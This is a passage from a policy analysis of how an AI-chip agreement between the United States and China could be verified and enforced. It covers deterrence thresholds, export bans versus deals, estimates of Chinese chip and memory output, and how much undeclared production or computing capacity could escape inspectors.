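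Data centres on foreign soil would serve as a physical deposit. *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a US–Chinese agreement to slow AI development, would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a government could be tempted to seize or destroy such valuable and vulnerable assets during a false alarm. A bank deposit avoids that danger, but the government that made it could still fear confiscation.

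Offering market access for chips that attest would reward selective deployment if foreign buyers judged each chip separately. Buyers could check the chips they bought themselves, but they would have no grounds to complain about the chips Huawei sold at home, so Huawei would risk no export sales by selling ungoverned chips there. Export sales would not supply a hidden production line with parts, but they would bring in revenue and give fabs more practice, which tends to raise yield.

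If access depended on all of China's chips complying, the full 9 units would be at stake. Foreign buyers could not tell whether China met that condition, because they examine only exported chips. Someone would still have to inspect inside China.

Automatic suspension governs how the United States responds to a finding, and it can protect any benefit that continues over time. Without it, American officials would have to decide after each finding whether to stop deliveries, and if they acted on only half of the findings, the threshold would halve. Automatic suspension would keep the threshold at 0.90.

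If the suspension always ended after a year, China would risk only 0.9 of a unit and the threshold would fall to 0.09. Deliveries should instead resume when China has declared the hidden chips and put them under the agreement, which would also take away some of the gain from hiding them. This rule would also help with false alarms. A compliant China could clear itself by opening the building, which a violator could not do, and would lose only a few months' deliveries, or about a quarter of a unit for three months.

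### Doubt about Washington

These thresholds, apart from those in the last column, assume that the United States keeps paying while China complies. If Beijing sees a 20% chance each year that Washington will stop for reasons of its own, next year's benefit is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of this year's. With *p* = 0.10, the threshold for metered supply drops to

0.72 × 0.10/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.26.

To bring the threshold back to 0.9, inspectors would have to raise their yearly chance of detection from 10% to 35%.

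Even 0.26 is too high, because it assumes that hidden chips become worthless when Washington quits, which is when China would most need them. If the chips kept yielding *b* every year even after the deal ended, the threshold would be about 0.07. That is too low, since chips wear out and China could build openly once the agreement was over. The true figure probably lies between the two, closer to 0.07 if China hides chips mainly as insurance.

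The risk that the partner quits weakens the deposit most. The deposit's threshold at signing falls from 1.00 to 0.11, because a partner that quits might also keep the money. Milestone tranches are weakened slightly less than metered supply because China receives more of their value early. Only paying everything up front would remove the risk to China, but that would not deter any cheating.

Recent American policy gives Beijing grounds for doubt. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticises the deal. That December, Trump offered China the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, for a 25% share, as FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes. The Commerce Department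 began considering licences case by case in January 2026.

On November 16 the United States imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there remotely, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Congress may soon add an 18-month ban on newer chips.

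Nvidia's halt in shipments is not clear evidence that Washington broke a promise. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. Earlier that month, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing itself had withheld import approval, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). But a Chinese planner deciding how far to rely on American supplies would notice how often the rules had changed.

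The promises in the current trade truce are very short-term. Washington has suspended a rule that would apply its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. In November it extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). In return, Beijing extended its own waivers by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

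Short reciprocal renewals limit what either side can lose to the other, and so far both have renewed. But the risk of a lapse builds up over repeated renewals. If each had a 96% chance of going through, a year with six renewals would have a 22% chance of a lapse. In *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. This shows what Beijing is content to have said in public, which may differ from what its officials believe.

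Nobody has measured the chance that Washington would quit a chip bargain, so the 20% is only an illustration. For a rough comparison, the *AI 2040* scenario's own analysis gives its proposed agreement about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, according to Friedman. If that risk is spread evenly, it is 6.3% a year, which would lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.54. The estimate includes collapses caused by China, but it assumes that both governments have become seriously alarmed about AI. A bargain over memory chips would have weaker support in Washington.

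A deal might last longer as a formal treaty. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Julian Nyarko analysed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, and found that treaties approved by the Senate outlasted executive agreements. Nyarko attributes this to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, which makes a treaty a sign of stronger commitment.

The finding needs some caution. As Koremenos (2019) explains in a reply, Nyarko measures durability by when an agreement drops out of *Treaties in Force*, an official American list. An agreement can stay on the list while one side neglects it. Presidents may also save treaties for promises they already expect to last, although Nyarko tried to control for such differences. The United States can also withdraw from a treaty the Senate has approved, as it did in 2019 when it left the 1987 missile treaty after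 accusing Russia of violating it. A chip treaty would need 67 votes in a Senate that may soon vote to tighten controls on China.

Having several supplier countries would be another safeguard. If half of the benefits came from countries that would keep delivering after the United States left the deal, the threshold would be 0.58 instead of 0.26. South Korea could in principle supply memory, and the Netherlands could provide servicing. But Washington has often pressed both governments to restrict sales to China, so Beijing might not treat their promises as independent.

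A good agreement would make it easy for Washington to stop deliveries after a finding of a violation and hard to stop them for any other reason. These aims conflict, because a president who wanted to leave the agreement could look for a finding to justify doing so. An outside panel with the power to confirm findings would reassure Beijing, but it would slow the response to a real violation.

### China's shrinking need for supplies

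Washington could lose its leverage over Beijing even if it were perfectly reliable. If China's own production made the metered supplies 20% less valuable each year, this would affect the threshold in the same way as a 20% chance that Washington would quit, and the threshold would again start at 0.26.

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) suggest that H200 imports may be a temporary bridge for China while its domestic capacity grows. They cite reports that Beijing has made some approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips, in a 70:30 ratio. They also warn that each added layer of monitoring or conditions can shorten the period in which China depends on American supplies. A governance bargain would add such conditions.

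This favours supplies that China will find hard to replace. Tang and Tran wrote about finished chips, a market where Huawei already competes. Servicing for foreign lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, would probably keep its value longer, but the US government would be more reluctant to offer it.

### What counts as a violation under a ban

The main alternative to a bargain is tighter export restrictions, up to a complete ban on sales of advanced chips and equipment to China. A ban gives China no benefits to collect while cheating and does not require Beijing's cooperation, but it is a weak way to learn what China is doing.

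An export ban limits what American firms and their partners may sell. It does not make ungoverned Ascend chips illegal in China, so Huawei could stockpile them without breaking any agreement. China would not have made any declaration about the chips or be obliged to allow inspections. American agencies could still find the stockpile through satellites or informants, but it would not be evidence of cheating.

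Arms controllers have long considered bans easier to verify than limits. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, give two reasons: one sighting of a completely banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation, and a ban ends the lawful training, testing and repair that could serve as cover for hidden weapons. But they have in mind a ban that both sides have accepted and that covers the weapon itself. A treaty under which China gave up AI chips altogether would have these advantages, but no one expects it to sign such a treaty.

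An export ban has the first advantage only for foreign chips. If the United States sold no Nvidia chips to China, finding one in a Chinese data centre would show that somebody had broken the law or that the chip predated the ban. But Washington has licensed H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and several had each received about 10,000 by November 2026, so an H200 in China may now be there legally.

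The H200 licences also show that an inducement without inspection rights provides little evidence of how the chips are used. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), exporters must certify that the chips will have no military or intelligence use, that customers will screen their own users, and that there is a plan to protect the chips physically. These are sellers' promises about what happens in another country, and Tang and Tran consider them hard to audit once the chips are in China, where front companies can hide the real user. Washington is allowing the sale of chips, as it would under a deal, but with little more evidence of their use than it would have under a ban.

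### What a deal adds

In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) proposed that a treaty allowing some weapons could keep many of the advantages of a ban if every permitted weapon carried a tag that was hard to copy. They were writing about a planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which might have covered more than 140,000 tanks, guns and other items in 21 countries. Inspectors could not count them all, but with tags they would not have to, because a single untagged tank would be a violation.

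Attestation could do the same for chips. An agreement would register every permitted chip, and any AI chip that could not produce a valid signature would break the rules, whoever owned it. This is harder than with tanks because an inspector has to enter a building to see a chip, and because China would make the tag as well as the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for features built into chips. A separate tag made jointly by both sides might help. On a short-notice visit, inspectors could ask to see one tag for every chip in the room.

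A deal would also start from a declared number of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend first locating chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then tracking them. They think this is more reliable than hoping to discover secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Even a false declaration is useful, because inspectors can compare it with figures for wafers, memory and electricity.

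A refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of a hidden fab, but under an agreement it could still be a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that the rules can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. Washington could then suspend chip deliveries without proving that a hidden fab exists.

A single permitted purchasing channel, like the one in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, would also let inspectors learn from orders. If all HBM and equipment had to pass through it, buying from a broker would be a violation in itself. Suppliers' service records would provide an independent check on declared production, since machines wear out with use. If a fab declared 7,000 wafers a month but its machines consumed parts at the rate expected for 10,000, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference.

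Location signals could help decide where to look. Tang and Tran describe prototypes that locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is too coarse to identify a building but enough to flag a chip that has stopped responding or is in the wrong country.

### One clue under each arrangement

Bayes' rule shows how much this could strengthen a single clue. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing a clue equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how likely the clue would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

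Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that China is running a large hidden computing project. They then learn that an obscure Chinese company has bought a large batch of HBM through a broker.

Under a ban, many ordinary companies buy through brokers because they have no other source, so a brokered purchase is weak evidence that the project exists. If analysts would see such a purchase in 60% of years with the project and 40% without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Seeing one would then raise the probability of the project from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 14% (1.5 to 9), which few governments would act on.

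Under a deal with an official channel, honest companies have little reason to use a broker, so suppose the clue appears in only 2% of years without a hidden project. A violator would also be more careful, which might lower the chance of the clue appearing in a year with a hidden project from 60% to 40%. The ratio is now 20, the odds become 20 to 9, and the probability of a hidden project rises to 69%. That is short of proof, but it would justify demanding an inspection. Analysts would need eight independent clues with a ratio of 1.5 to move that far.

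All these frequencies are invented, and the result depends heavily on how honest companies behave. If the official channel were so slow that honest companies bypassed it in 10% of years, the ratio would fall to 4 and the probability to 31%. Prompt deliveries would therefore make violations easier to recognise. If no suspicious purchase were discovered in a year, the probability would change little under either arrangement, falling from 10% to about 7% under the ban and 6% under the deal.

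### How a deal could help a violator

The strongest objection to a deal is that the inducement may do more for Chinese AI than cheating would. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026. If Washington cared only about how much computing power China had, preventing a few thousand ungoverned chips would not make up for supplying that many. Requiring the supplied chips to attest would let the United States see some of what they were doing, but China would still have the computing power. Offering servicing or market access for other products instead would add less to it.

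A deal can also provide cover for cheating, because lawful orders, deliveries and trained staff make unlawful ones less conspicuous. This is the reverse of Fetter and Garwin's second argument for a ban. Suppose suppliers delivered enough memory for 500,000 chips a year and accepted that 2% of stacks would break. False reports of breakage could then hide enough memory for 10,000 chips a year. Requiring the fab to return broken stacks would prevent most of this diversion. No comparable accounting exists for people, and an engineer who has learned to package chips on a declared line can do the same work on an undeclared one.

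The United States could stop sending parts and engineers, but it could not take back the know-how that visiting engineers had already passed on to Chinese technicians. If the supplier's own staff did the servicing and did not train the customer's staff, know-how would transfer more slowly, but some would still transfer over ten years.

Inspections may draw attention away from undeclared fabs. Inspectors have a right to visit declared fabs, and their reports will be full of details about them. An intelligence agency with a fixed budget might spend less on searching for undeclared fabs once the declared ones appeared compliant. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones, and an agreement could reserve money and short-notice visits for such searches. That would protect the inspectors' work on hidden sites, but no agreement could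 stop a national intelligence agency from moving its analysts to other work.

The side offering the inducement may also not want to find violations. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the three months to October 25, 2026. A 25% government charge on the full value of those sales would come to about $600 million. Memory and equipment makers would have similar interests in a future bargain, and a president who had presented it as a success would have a political interest in protecting it.

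Delay in ending benefits after a violation is discovered can do a lot of damage on its own. The American dispute with Moscow over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the treaty limiting missile defences, lasted from 1983 to 1993, according to NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018). If benefits continued for ten years after a chip violation came to light, the threshold for metered supply would fall from 0.90 to 0.31.

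Automatic suspension would prevent officials from ignoring a finding, but it would also give them a stronger reason to avoid making one. A panel that included other countries could issue findings on a fixed timetable without Washington's approval, and suppliers could send their service records to it directly. But the best evidence of a hidden plant might come from American spies, and no rule could force a reluctant government to share it.

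A more basic difficulty, according to Friedman, is that good monitoring cannot produce a bargain if Washington won't accept the terms that would satisfy Beijing, or Beijing won't accept those that would satisfy Washington. The compliance condition leads to the same problem, because deterring a valuable violation takes a large *v*, and Congress is now trying to withhold the supplies worth most to China. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Here, that suggests a small metered supply in return for the feature on a limited class of chips. With less at stake, this arrangement would deter only modest cheating, but Washington would also lose less if China cheated.

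## What is known of China's chip production, and how many chips could go unrecorded

Inspectors can spot a false declaration more easily if they know roughly how many AI chips China makes. Outsiders know little more than the order of magnitude. Their estimates rest on company filings, trade data, anonymous sources, dismantled products and models that combine all of these.

### How many AI chips China makes

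The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing capacity of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the capacity that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce. Epoch assumed that memory limits Huawei's output and calculated how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
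|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's shipping plans, but the breakdown is less certain. Epoch inferred the smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. The 750,000 figure is a reported plan. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) gives the same number for Huawei's newest chips, but this probably refers to the same plan and is not a second estimate.

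Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at 805,000 chips. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The officials may have left out chips containing dies made abroad, which the report includes.

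An agreement would have to cover other designers besides Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese designers had sold 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 78% of that capacity, but nine other companies together sold almost as many chips as Huawei, about 1.2 million, though theirs were weaker. ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other. Chinese fabs' records would also not include smuggled foreign chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

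### Wafers and yield

SMIC makes its best chips on "7 nm-class" processes. The label refers to a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers mean more densely packed transistors. In early 2025, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put SMIC's 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month. Industry sources told CSIS that the company was aiming for 50,000 by the end of that year. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 for the end of 2025, 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027. These are capacities for all advanced chips, including phone processors.

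China probably has little spare chipmaking capacity, so wafers for hidden chips would have to come from other customers' orders. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That figure does not show how busy its advanced lines were, but *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage there.

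Yield is less certain. CSIS's sources said that about 20% of SMIC's Ascend dies worked fully, while the *Financial Times* reported about 40% in February 2025. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance. A wafer holds roughly 80 dies, so it would produce about 16 good dies at the lower estimate and about 32 at the higher one.

Yields on other products offer a rough test. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

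*Y* = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. An Ascend 910B die covers 6.66 cm² and a recent Huawei phone processor 1.37 cm². CSIS gives SMIC's phone processors a yield of 50% to 70%. Even the top of that range implies only about 18% for the Ascend die, whereas a 40% Ascend yield would imply 83% for the phone processor. This fits CSIS's 20% better, though both CSIS figures come from similar sources and SMIC has had more than a year to improve since then.

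Huawei has also made the dies smaller, and so easier to produce. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 4 cm² each instead of two of 6.66 cm². The formula gives a 38% yield for the new die at the defect rate that gives 20% for the old one. An inspector therefore could not treat such a jump as suspicious, or use last year's yield to estimate this year's.

### Memory

CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, is only starting to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. In October 2026 it planned to begin making an advanced type of HBM within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) attributes these figures to Reuters.

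Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may prove too high. Epoch assumes that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and allows five months from wafer to finished chip. But according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch uses, expects CXMT to reach 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

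Downing also reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. A Chinese plant may be producing more than it admits, or Huawei may be drawing on foreign supplies. Outsiders therefore cannot trace HBM, the component that most limits China's chip output.

### Foreign machines and upkeep

Chinese fabs still rely heavily on foreign equipment. The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the leading foreign toolmakers. By a different measure, China's total imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Silverado (2026), which links these imports to expansion in older kinds of chips. Bresnick reports that Beijing has told fabs to buy half their machines at home, but China has not been able to replace foreign lithography machines.

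Because of this dependence, foreign suppliers know some of what happens inside the fabs, though less than they once did. Chinese fabs have been upgrading older ASML lithography machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, according to a *Financial Times* report that the House committee cites. ASML's service records would not show such work. American officials who want to check where a machine has gone need permission from Chinese authorities, may wait weeks or months, and visit under escort. The committee has a reason to stress these gaps because it wants tighter export controls, but service records still cannot be a complete check on production.

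### Plants and supplies that stayed out of view

In August 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's main lobby group, had warned its members that Huawei was assembling a network of chip plants under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more.

Two companies later linked to this network, SiEn and Pensun, had told American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips, and they denied any affiliation with Huawei. The Commerce Department put both on its export blacklist in December 2024, more than fifteen months after the warning. By then, CSIS's sources said, the companies were negotiating to sell stockpiled American machines to SMIC's 7 nm plant, and they completed the sale in early 2025. The companies needed an American licence to move the machines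 legally, but the machines were already in China, where Washington could not stop the transfer. This account rests on anonymous sources, but it explains how SMIC could plan to more than double its output despite a shortage of these machines.

Huawei's equipment purchases were easier to trace than what it owned. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis also described an automated overhead track that carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, so that they work as one plant. An inspector with access to only one fab could not account for that fab's wafers.

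Huawei's largest known hidden supply of dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020, but it made AI dies for a Chinese design company called Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Researchers discovered this in October 2024 when they found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Epoch dates the purchases to 2024, so they were discovered within months, but Huawei already had the dies.

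Estimating the quantity took longer. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote of thousands of wafers, a volume it considered low compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. Officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis (Patel et al.) put the number above 2.9 million and concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. Under an agreement, the other parties might likewise learn that China was cheating long before they knew by how much.

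China also built up a large stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly legally. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between when the United States announced controls in December 2024 and when it enforced them. Some HBM still arrived afterwards on non-working chips, apparently so that buyers could remove and reuse it. SemiAnalysis noticed this in the suppliers' revenue and raised it privately in January 2025.

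Work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography followed a similar course. EUV machines print the finest patterns, only ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Months before that report, CSIS quoted a Shenzhen investor who described thousands of people working on EUV in the city, at a site visible on Google Earth.

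Most of the buildings were visible, but who controlled them, what they were for or who would receive the goods stayed hidden. That suggests a violator would be more likely to misuse a known fab than to build a secret one. The speed of these discoveries is weak evidence about the chance of finding the next violation, because undetected cases can't be counted. On the other hand, the people who made the discoveries had no right to inspect anything, and inspectors with that right might do better.

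### The recording gap

The simplest way to leave chips out of a declaration is to understate the yield. Suppose a declared production line processes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, or 1.2 million dies a month. Its true yield is 40%, but the fab reports 35%. Each finished chip needs two working dies and eight HBM stacks, and we assume for simplicity that nothing breaks in packaging.

| Per month | True | Declared | Unrecorded |
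|---|---|---|---|
| Working dies | 480,000 | 420,000 | 60,000 |
| Finished chips | 240,000 | 210,000 | 30,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,920,000 | 1,680,000 | 240,000 |

The fab has hidden one eighth of its output by reporting a yield five percentage points too low, which is much less than the twenty points by which outside estimates of SMIC's yield have differed. If each chip were as powerful as an Ascend 910C (about 0.77 of an H100, by ChinaTalk's figures), the hidden chips would add up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in a little over four months.

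This hypothetical line would make almost twice as many chips in a year as Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026. But if one eighth of Epoch's 880,000 H100-equivalents went unrecorded, the year's hidden output would still be 110,000, more than the 100,000 H100s that O'Gara and colleagues gave in 2025 as typical for a frontier developer.

Comparing yields across products would not reveal the lie. By the defect formula, the phone-processor yield would be 83% if the Ascend yield were 40%, and 81% if it were 35%. That difference of two percentage points is well within normal variation.

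Watching the tests would work much better. If inspectors picked 50 wafers at random and watched the fab test every die on them, they could estimate the true yield with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, assuming that average yield typically varies by about 10 points from wafer to wafer, on top of chance variation within each wafer. If the fab misreported its yield by five points, the discrepancy would be about three standard errors. It would be hard to get inspectors into the test room and to make sure that the test equipment does not reject good dies.

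Memory provides a second check, because the hidden dies need 240,000 HBM stacks a month, or 2.9 million a year. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million in 2026. If foreign companies supplied the HBM, inspectors could compare deliveries with finished chips.

Chinese HBM would weaken this check because CXMT's yield is even less certain than SMIC's. If CXMT reported that 25% of its memory worked when the true figure was 28.6%, it would also hide one eighth of its output. Packaging losses add further uncertainty. CSIS's sources said about a quarter of Ascend 910Cs failed at that stage, and each reported failure removes two dies and eight HBM stacks from the count of usable parts.

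Counting HBM would miss the Ascend 950PR. Half the chips in Epoch's estimate for 2026 use slower memory, probably similar to that in phones, which China produces in far larger quantities than HBM. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for the leading language models or for running them at scale, so an HBM count would still help limit the most worrying uses. But an agreement that defined an AI chip by its HBM would exclude these chips, and inspectors would have to count dies and packages instead to include them.

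### Lessons from nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar arithmetic to check that states do not divert nuclear material. For each plant and period it calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero, even when nothing has been diverted, because every measurement has error. A large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error has a standard error of 80 kg. To detect a diversion 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. Accounting alone therefore can't reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at such a plant, so the agency adds seals, cameras and frequent inspections.

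The imaginary chip line makes 5.76 million working dies a year. If inspectors could estimate that total with a standard error of 3%, they would very probably notice the 720,000 missing dies. At the same false-alarm rate, they would miss a gap half that size about one time in three.

Inspectors can count dies exactly, which is an advantage over plutonium. Each wafer holds a known number of dies, and each die either works or does not. In the example, the fab claims 780,000 rejects a month but has only 720,000. If the agreement required it to keep its rejects, inspectors would find 60,000 missing. They would also have to count the blank wafers coming in, because otherwise the fab could make up the difference with dies from unrecorded wafers. The disadvantage is that, while an operator's records cannot change whether a material is plutonium, a die is classified as waste by a test that the fab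 itself runs.

Dies stockpiled before a chip agreement took effect would be a serious problem for it. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but enough memory for only 805,000, which would leave dies for 370,000 more chips without memory. Nobody outside China knows how many of these dies remain. If Beijing left them out of its first declaration, even perfect records of later production would not reveal them, and China could use memory supplied as an inducement to turn them into ungoverned chips.

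### Could China hide a whole fab?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to be covert today, and expects this to remain true for the next few years. It also argues that governments could track every new AI chip, or stop production if necessary, because so few companies are essential to making them. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, three companies produce HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

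None of these companies is Chinese, and China has already found ways around several of them. SMIC makes 7 nm-class dies without EUV, using older ASML machines. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough of these machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month, a figure that includes wafers made on its less advanced 14 nm process. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, and many of the machines for bonding chips together are not subject to export controls, according to Epoch. HBM still limits China's production, but that limit is shrinking. Allied governments could halt production in Taiwan or South Korea but not at SMIC, where only Beijing could do so.

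The claim also depends on what counts as a frontier chip. If a frontier chip must match Nvidia's latest, China cannot make one even openly. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak computing speed of an Ascend 950. But a limit on AI development would have to cover total computing capacity, and a violator could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this would take more power and be less efficient.

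To make 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents in a year, China would need about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with two dies and half the computing speed of an H100. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, and at a 38% yield, about 54 would work. If one package in five failed, China would need about 9,200 wafers, or fewer than 800 a month. That is around 1.3% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026.

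A secret fab of that size would be possible but a very poor investment. It would need at least one of each of dozens of kinds of machine, most of which would be idle much of the time, and experienced engineers whose absence from SMIC somebody might notice. Diverting 1.3% of the wafers from SMIC's existing lines would be far cheaper. Koopmanschap and Barten may therefore be right that a covert fab is impractical, but this gives little protection because China could hide the same production in its large existing fabs.

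A hidden fab would make more sense as insurance against the collapse of the agreement, or if inspectors watched the declared lines closely. It would most likely be an existing fab for older chips that quietly adds an advanced line, because it would already have power, clean rooms and a reason to import equipment. The House committee cites a Reuters report that Huali, another Chinese chipmaker, was preparing a 7 nm line at its Shanghai plant with unidentified suppliers, which reporters learned of before production had begun. Dismantling finished products can also reveal a new process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes this for SMIC's latest process. But this only works for chips that are on sale, which chips made for a secret military data centre would not be.

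Memory is currently much harder to hide than wafers. The 200,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about five sixths of the Chinese HBM that Epoch expects Huawei to obtain in 2026. That much missing memory would be conspicuous, unless Huawei used smuggled or stockpiled memory instead. By 2028, Epoch expects Chinese HBM to support nearly a million H100-equivalents a year, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about a tenth of the supply. If an agreement relied on counting memory, its checks on CXMT would have to become stricter over the next two years to remain as effective as they would be today.

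## Studies of how much undeclared computing capacity could stay hidden

Chips that China left out of its declaration would still need a building, electricity and people to run them, so the other side could search for data centres as well as for gaps in factory records. Two studies from 2026 estimate how much computing capacity might escape such a search. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what share of the world's AI chips China could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre has to be before it looks like a supermarket or an office.

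### A share of the world's chips

A separate analysis of covert projects accompanies *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that would put Chinese data centres in Canada. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins, and that China is competent at diverting them and the United States at searching for them. The forecasters estimate that China would then enter the deal with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity hidden, without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. They see a 20% chance that the true share lies outside this range.

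The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell new chips only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Next they locate the existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide easily, and they can trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Finally, they move the chips into data centres that each side can audit. The forecasters expect this process to account for 98.5% of chips.

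Customer records are more useful for tracking American chips than Chinese ones. An American court could order Nvidia to hand over its records, but Huawei's are in China, and the Chinese government could alter them before sharing them.

In one place Alexander treats the missing 1.5% as a share of all chips, and in another as a share of China's chips, which makes a tenfold difference. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each is worth about one H100, 1.5% of them is 300,000 H100-equivalents. Going by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. The project's own range refers to world capacity, and at today's scale it would run from 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% to 14% of China's total.

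The 110,000 H100-equivalents that China could hide in 2026 by understating Huawei's yield would be about 0.5% of the world's stock, well within that range.

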